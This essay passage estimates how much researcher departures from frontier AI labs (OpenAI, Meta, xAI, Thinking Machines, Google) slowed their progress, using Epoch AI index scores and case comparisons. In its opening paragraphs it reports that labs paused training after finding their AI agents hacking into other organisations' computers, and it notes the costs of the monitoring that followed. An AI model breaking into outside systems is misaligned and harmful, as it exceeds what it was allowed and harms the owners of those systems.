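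It isn't clear that staff pressure caused the pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry saw them as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier". But both companies had just discovered that their models were breaking into other organisations' computers, and would have had good reason to stop anyway. Steven Adler, who has since co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, so a rival could use the time to catch up.

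The safeguards that resulted from the pauses may slow the labs more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If such monitoring took a tenth of a lab's experimental compute, and algorithmic progress rises with compute to the power of 0.43, as one forecaster expects, the lab would lose about eight days a year.

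## Checking the estimates against real departures

Frontier labs have lost many well-known researchers since 2024, but these departures can't be used to check most of the estimates, because the estimated losses are a matter of days and no public measure of AI progress is that precise.

### How large an effect would show

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by about 14 to 15 points a year, so a lab that slows by 1 per cent for a year finishes about 0.15 points lower than it otherwise would have.

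Epoch AI's revisions to its scores can be ten times as large. Between an earlier edition and the one based on data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 gained 1.5 points and Meta's Muse Spark lost 2. Claude Fable 5 moved from just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to just ahead of it, although neither model had changed. The top models' scores also have a 90 per cent interval about 6 points wide.

The frontier doesn't advance smoothly. In June 2026, Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for the next leading model ran from 3 points below the trend to 5 points above it. A year-long slowdown would have to reach about 21 per cent to push the frontier 3 points below the trend. If a is 0.4 and q is 0.5, a slowdown that large would require a net loss of about three quarters of the research labour at all the leading labs combined.

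Larger changes do show up. Epoch AI found that the frontier's pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in the length of task a model can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40 per cent that October. The halving in Coelho's question would be a slowdown about as large as the first of these speedups. The frontier would fall 3 points below the trend in about five months, though nobody would know until a lab released a new leading model.

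### Before and after each wave

The table shows how fast each lab's best score rose before and after it lost people or, in one case, hired them. Each figure is the rise over the period, converted to a yearly rate and based on Epoch AI's September data.

| Lab and event | Points a year before | Points a year after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, departures of 2024 | 2 (March 2023 to May 2024) | 17 (May 2024 to August 2025) |
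| OpenAI, losses to Meta in mid-2025 | 15 (September 2024 to June 2025) | 16 (June 2025 to April 2026) |
| Meta, hiring in mid-2025 | 6 (July 2024 to April 2025) | 19 (April 2025 to April 2026) |
| xAI, departures from February 2026 | 8.5 (July 2025 to February 2026) | 8.4 (February to August 2026) |
| Google, departures from June 2026 | 9 (June 2025 to June 2026) | 16 (June to August 2026) |

None of the labs slowed noticeably after losing people. OpenAI's pace rose eightfold after the 2024 departures, though the departures didn't cause the increase. Other changes at the labs were so much larger than the effect the formula predicts that they would have hidden it.

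### OpenAI in 2024

According to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the departures Kokotajlo described had left OpenAI with only about 16 of its roughly 30 safety staff by August 2024. The 14 or so who left were about 1.8 per cent of the 770 people the company employed at the end of 2023. They included a co-founder, and they left after the chief scientist resigned in May.

If the 14 were average researchers, and h and c were both 0.3, OpenAI lost about 16 hours of progress over the following year, or 0.03 points on the index. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the 14 weren't trying to make models more capable. Even if everyone who left that year had together done a tenth of OpenAI's research, the company would have slowed by only about 1 per cent.

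Meanwhile, OpenAI had found a better method in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored only 2.6 points more than GPT-4 had 14 months earlier. o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out four months after GPT-4o and scored nearly 8 points more. A new method normally takes longer than four months to develop, so OpenAI must have done much of the work before those researchers left. Their absence could have slowed the models that followed, but those improved quickly too.

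### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta spent heavily in 2025 to recruit researchers from its rivals, including OpenAI and Google. It hasn't published a full list of its recruits, so the share of each rival's staff that left is uncertain. Suppose a lab of 1,000 lost 20 people Meta had picked using the imperfect information described earlier. They would have done about 6 per cent of the lab's work. If average recruits replaced them and c was 0.3, the lab would have lost just under three days that year, or 0.1 points.

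OpenAI kept up its pace over the next ten months. Google's best score rose by 7 points between June and November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead. So losing researchers didn't cripple either lab, but a delay of three days would be too small to show up in these results.

Meta itself cut its lag behind the leading model from about ten months to about five in a year. Llama 4 Maverick, its best model in April 2025, scored 11.6 points less than the leading model at the time. A year later, Muse Spark was 6 points behind.

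The new researchers probably deserve some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Llama 4 wasn't a reasoning model, so Meta could gain a lot just by adopting a method its rivals had already shown to work. Meta also had a new research organisation under a new leader. Axios reports that several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. By August 2026 Meta was 7 points behind again.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost a much larger share of its senior staff. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Nine of Musk's 11 co-founders had gone by mid-March, according to Fortune (2026), five of them before February. By the end of the month the last two had reportedly gone as well, including the head of the team that ran pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026)). More than 50 researchers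 and engineers left between the merger and May, as Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) recounts from earlier reports. At least 11 went to Meta and seven to Thinking Machines Lab.

xAI's total research staff isn't public, but an internal chat for its AI engineers had hundreds of members in August. If the company had 500 researchers and engineers in February, the 50 who left were a tenth of them. If those 50 did a quarter of the research, and new hires made up a tenth of the lost work while colleagues made up none, xAI would have slowed by about 5 per cent, or 0.7 points a year.

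The index can't show whether that happened. xAI's pace was almost the same before and after February 2026, but the comparison depends heavily on the score of Grok 4.20, the model xAI released that month. Epoch AI puts that score at 152.1, with a 90 per cent interval from 149.3 to 154.1. xAI sped up from 4 points a year to 14 if the true score is at the bottom of that interval, but slowed from 12 to 4 if it is at the top.

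xAI had already fallen behind before most of these people left. In July 2025 its best model was within 0.6 points of the frontier, but by February 2026 the gap was 4.1 points. Musk reorganised the company into four areas that month (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)), and in March he said that it "was not built right first time around" and would be rebuilt.

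xAI also started renting out computing power to its competitors. Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, which says Musk gave the engineers' chat the name "Sell compute because we can't compete". If the rentals had halved the chips available for xAI's own research, algorithmic progress would have fallen by about 26 per cent, assuming again that it rises with compute to the power of 0.43. Losing people who did a quarter of the research would have reduced it by only about 10 per cent.

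Later releases will be even harder to interpret. In mid-August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were there to help it catch up (Pearl 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*).

### Thinking Machines Lab

A small lab should be a better test, because a few people can be a large share of its staff. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, lost one co-founder to Meta in 2025. In January 2026, three more members of its founding team, two of them co-founders, returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). A fourth co-founder left later that year.

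The lab released its first product, a service for fine-tuning other companies' models, in October 2025, according to Contrary Research. It released its own two Inkling models in July 2026, six months after the January exits. The better one scored 150.2, about 12 points below the frontier.

Suppose the lab had 60 employees in January, and the three who left, 5 per cent of the staff, did a quarter of the research. Under the same assumptions as for xAI, their departure would have delayed Inkling by about nine days. If nobody could make up for any of their work, and progress depended entirely on people, the delay would have been about six weeks.

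Neither figure can be checked against the index, because the lab had no earlier model on it and its planned release date isn't public. The lab was also gaining people, including those from xAI. Small labs are a poor test because they have the shortest records, even though their losses are the largest relative to their size.

### Google in 2026

At least nine prominent researchers left Google between February and August 2026. One left in February. In June, a co-leader of the Gemini models joined OpenAI and a Nobel laureate joined Anthropic the same week (Southern (2026), *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Two more Gemini researchers were leaving for Anthropic, according to Сизов (2026), *Дослідники штучного інтелекту продовжують залишати Google*. On 5 August, four others, including Google's chief scientist and another Gemini co-leader, left to found a company called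 Discovery Loop (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*).

Nine people are less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 10,000 whom LinkedIn lists at Google DeepMind. If productivity across a staff of that size were lognormally distributed (σ = 1) and these nine were the most productive researchers, they would have done 1.7 per cent of the work. Losing them would delay the lab by little more than a day over a year, even if nobody replaced them or covered their work.

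That may be too low for those who led large teams. NDTV Profit's *Googlers Contend With Exit Of AI Pioneer And Most Google Person'* reports that the chief scientist had a smaller operational role in recent years but still linked the AI software and chip teams. Current and former employees said morale had dipped and hiring top researchers would become harder. If so, h would fall for later departures too.

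Whether Google's progress appears to speed up or slow down depends on where its record of scores is split. Its best score did not change from February to July 2026, then rose by 2.5 points on 13 August, eight days after the Discovery Loop founders left. Splitting the record in June shows the rate of improvement rising from 9 points a year to 16, while splitting it at the February release shows the rate falling from 12 to 5.

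The company changed in other ways too. The head of DeepMind gave up daily management, and his successor reports directly to Google's chief executive. Commentary collected in The Week's *Google* (2026) describes a turn towards commercial products and a plan to spend $205 billion in 2026. More chips could improve Gemini even if the remaining researchers did less.

### November 2023

The most famous threat of mass departure at an AI lab came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board took him back less than a week after firing him, and almost nobody left. Three directors whom Goldman describes as focused on safety lost their seats.

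The episode shows how much bargaining power the staff had when they acted together. A board can replace ten researchers, but if nearly everyone leaves, it is left with code and contracts that hardly anyone can use. Signing was also fairly low-risk, because the staff had somewhere else to work and most of their colleagues were signing too.

The OpenAI staff's threat to leave for Microsoft doesn't show how much output a lab would lose in a walkout. If nobody at OpenAI had worked for five days, the company would have lost about 0.1 points at the pace of progress at the time. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI might have collapsed as a frontier lab, but progress at the frontier might have been delayed only by the time they needed to set up again. They were threatening to continue the same work under another employer, so their near unanimity is weak evidence that they would join a stoppage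 meant to slow AI down.

### How comparisons go wrong

A departure can explain a late release only if the delay began or grew afterwards, and if the person who left was working on that model. *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Google had already postponed its flagship Gemini model several times before the August exits. Labs also delay models for reasons unrelated to staff, as OpenAI did when it paused training over security in August and September.

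A departure may have harmed a lab even if the lab's next model is good. Models come out months after most of the work on them, so a lab can keep releasing models that the departed researchers helped to build.

The same lag can make departures look harmful when they weren't. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported two researchers' exits from OpenAI together with early testers' poor reviews of GPT-6.2 (*华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守*). One of the two had announced his departure on 3 November, 15 days before the release. The model must have been nearly finished by then, so any effect of his absence will show up in later models.

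A sample of labs that are still releasing models leaves out the worst outcomes, which makes departures look safer than they are. Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought the founder of Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, back to work on Gemini. Former leaders of another start-up, Inflection, now run Microsoft's AI division. Neither start-up has a model in Epoch AI's September table, and neither does Safe Superintelligence, which lost its chief executive to Meta. Researchers can easily find such omissions by starting with a list of labs that existed before the departures and checking which ones have disappeared.

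Poor performance at a lab can also cause people to leave. xAI's gap to the frontier had widened before most of its 2026 leavers went, which suggests that trouble at the company helped drive them out. Their departures may then have made things worse, but a simple comparison would attribute all of the company's trouble to them.

A reorganisation can also cause both a departure and a fall in output. When Microsoft moved a research group called AI Frontiers into its AI division, the group's leader quit, saying the new managers had little interest in research (Mint's *Who is John Langford?*). If the group produces less next year, the reorganisation could be the reason, even though his absence will be an obvious explanation.

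Share prices react at once, but they have the same problem. Alphabet's value fell by about $175 billion on the day of the August changes, by 虎嗅网's estimate. It was the fourth time in six weeks that its shares had fallen on bad news about AI. Investors were judging the whole company's prospects, including the possibility that its scientists knew something investors didn't.

### What a fair comparison would need

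A fair comparison would start with a full count of who left and what they had been doing, which press lists of senior departures don't provide. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names ten people who left OpenAI in 2026, besides the safety manager whose exit prompted the article. The ten include the chief revenue, operating and marketing officers, and the article lists only one as a research scientist.

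The departures should also have causes unrelated to how the lab is doing, which is why studies of scientists and inventors use unexpected deaths. Visa lotteries could serve the same purpose, and resignations over ethical objections might too. Several Google DeepMind staff resigned in 2026 over contracts that let the US military use the company's models on classified networks (Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*). Their reasons had little to do with Gemini's progress, but they were few, and at least one worked on safety.

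Estimating how much departures slowed a lab would require comparing it with similar labs that lost nobody, which are hard to find because there are so few labs. Rivals that hired the departing researchers can't be used for comparison, because the new hires may speed them up.

Even with perfect baselines, there aren't enough labs to measure small effects from the index. A 90 per cent interval of 6 points means a standard deviation of about 1.8 for each score and 2.6 for the difference between two, if the errors are independent. A study would need about 1,200 yearly comparisons to detect an average slowdown of 1 per cent at two standard errors, which would take 200 years with six labs. Detecting a 10 per cent slowdown would take only about 12 comparisons, so two years might be enough.

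Labs could check these estimates much better than outsiders can. They can measure their algorithmic progress every month and compare projects that lost a member with similar projects that didn't. They also know when each project began, so they can separate the work leavers had finished from what came later. A lab could even run an experiment by offering sabbaticals to volunteers and choosing at random who goes first. Comparing the teams while the first group was away would give a direct estimate of how well colleagues cover for an absence.
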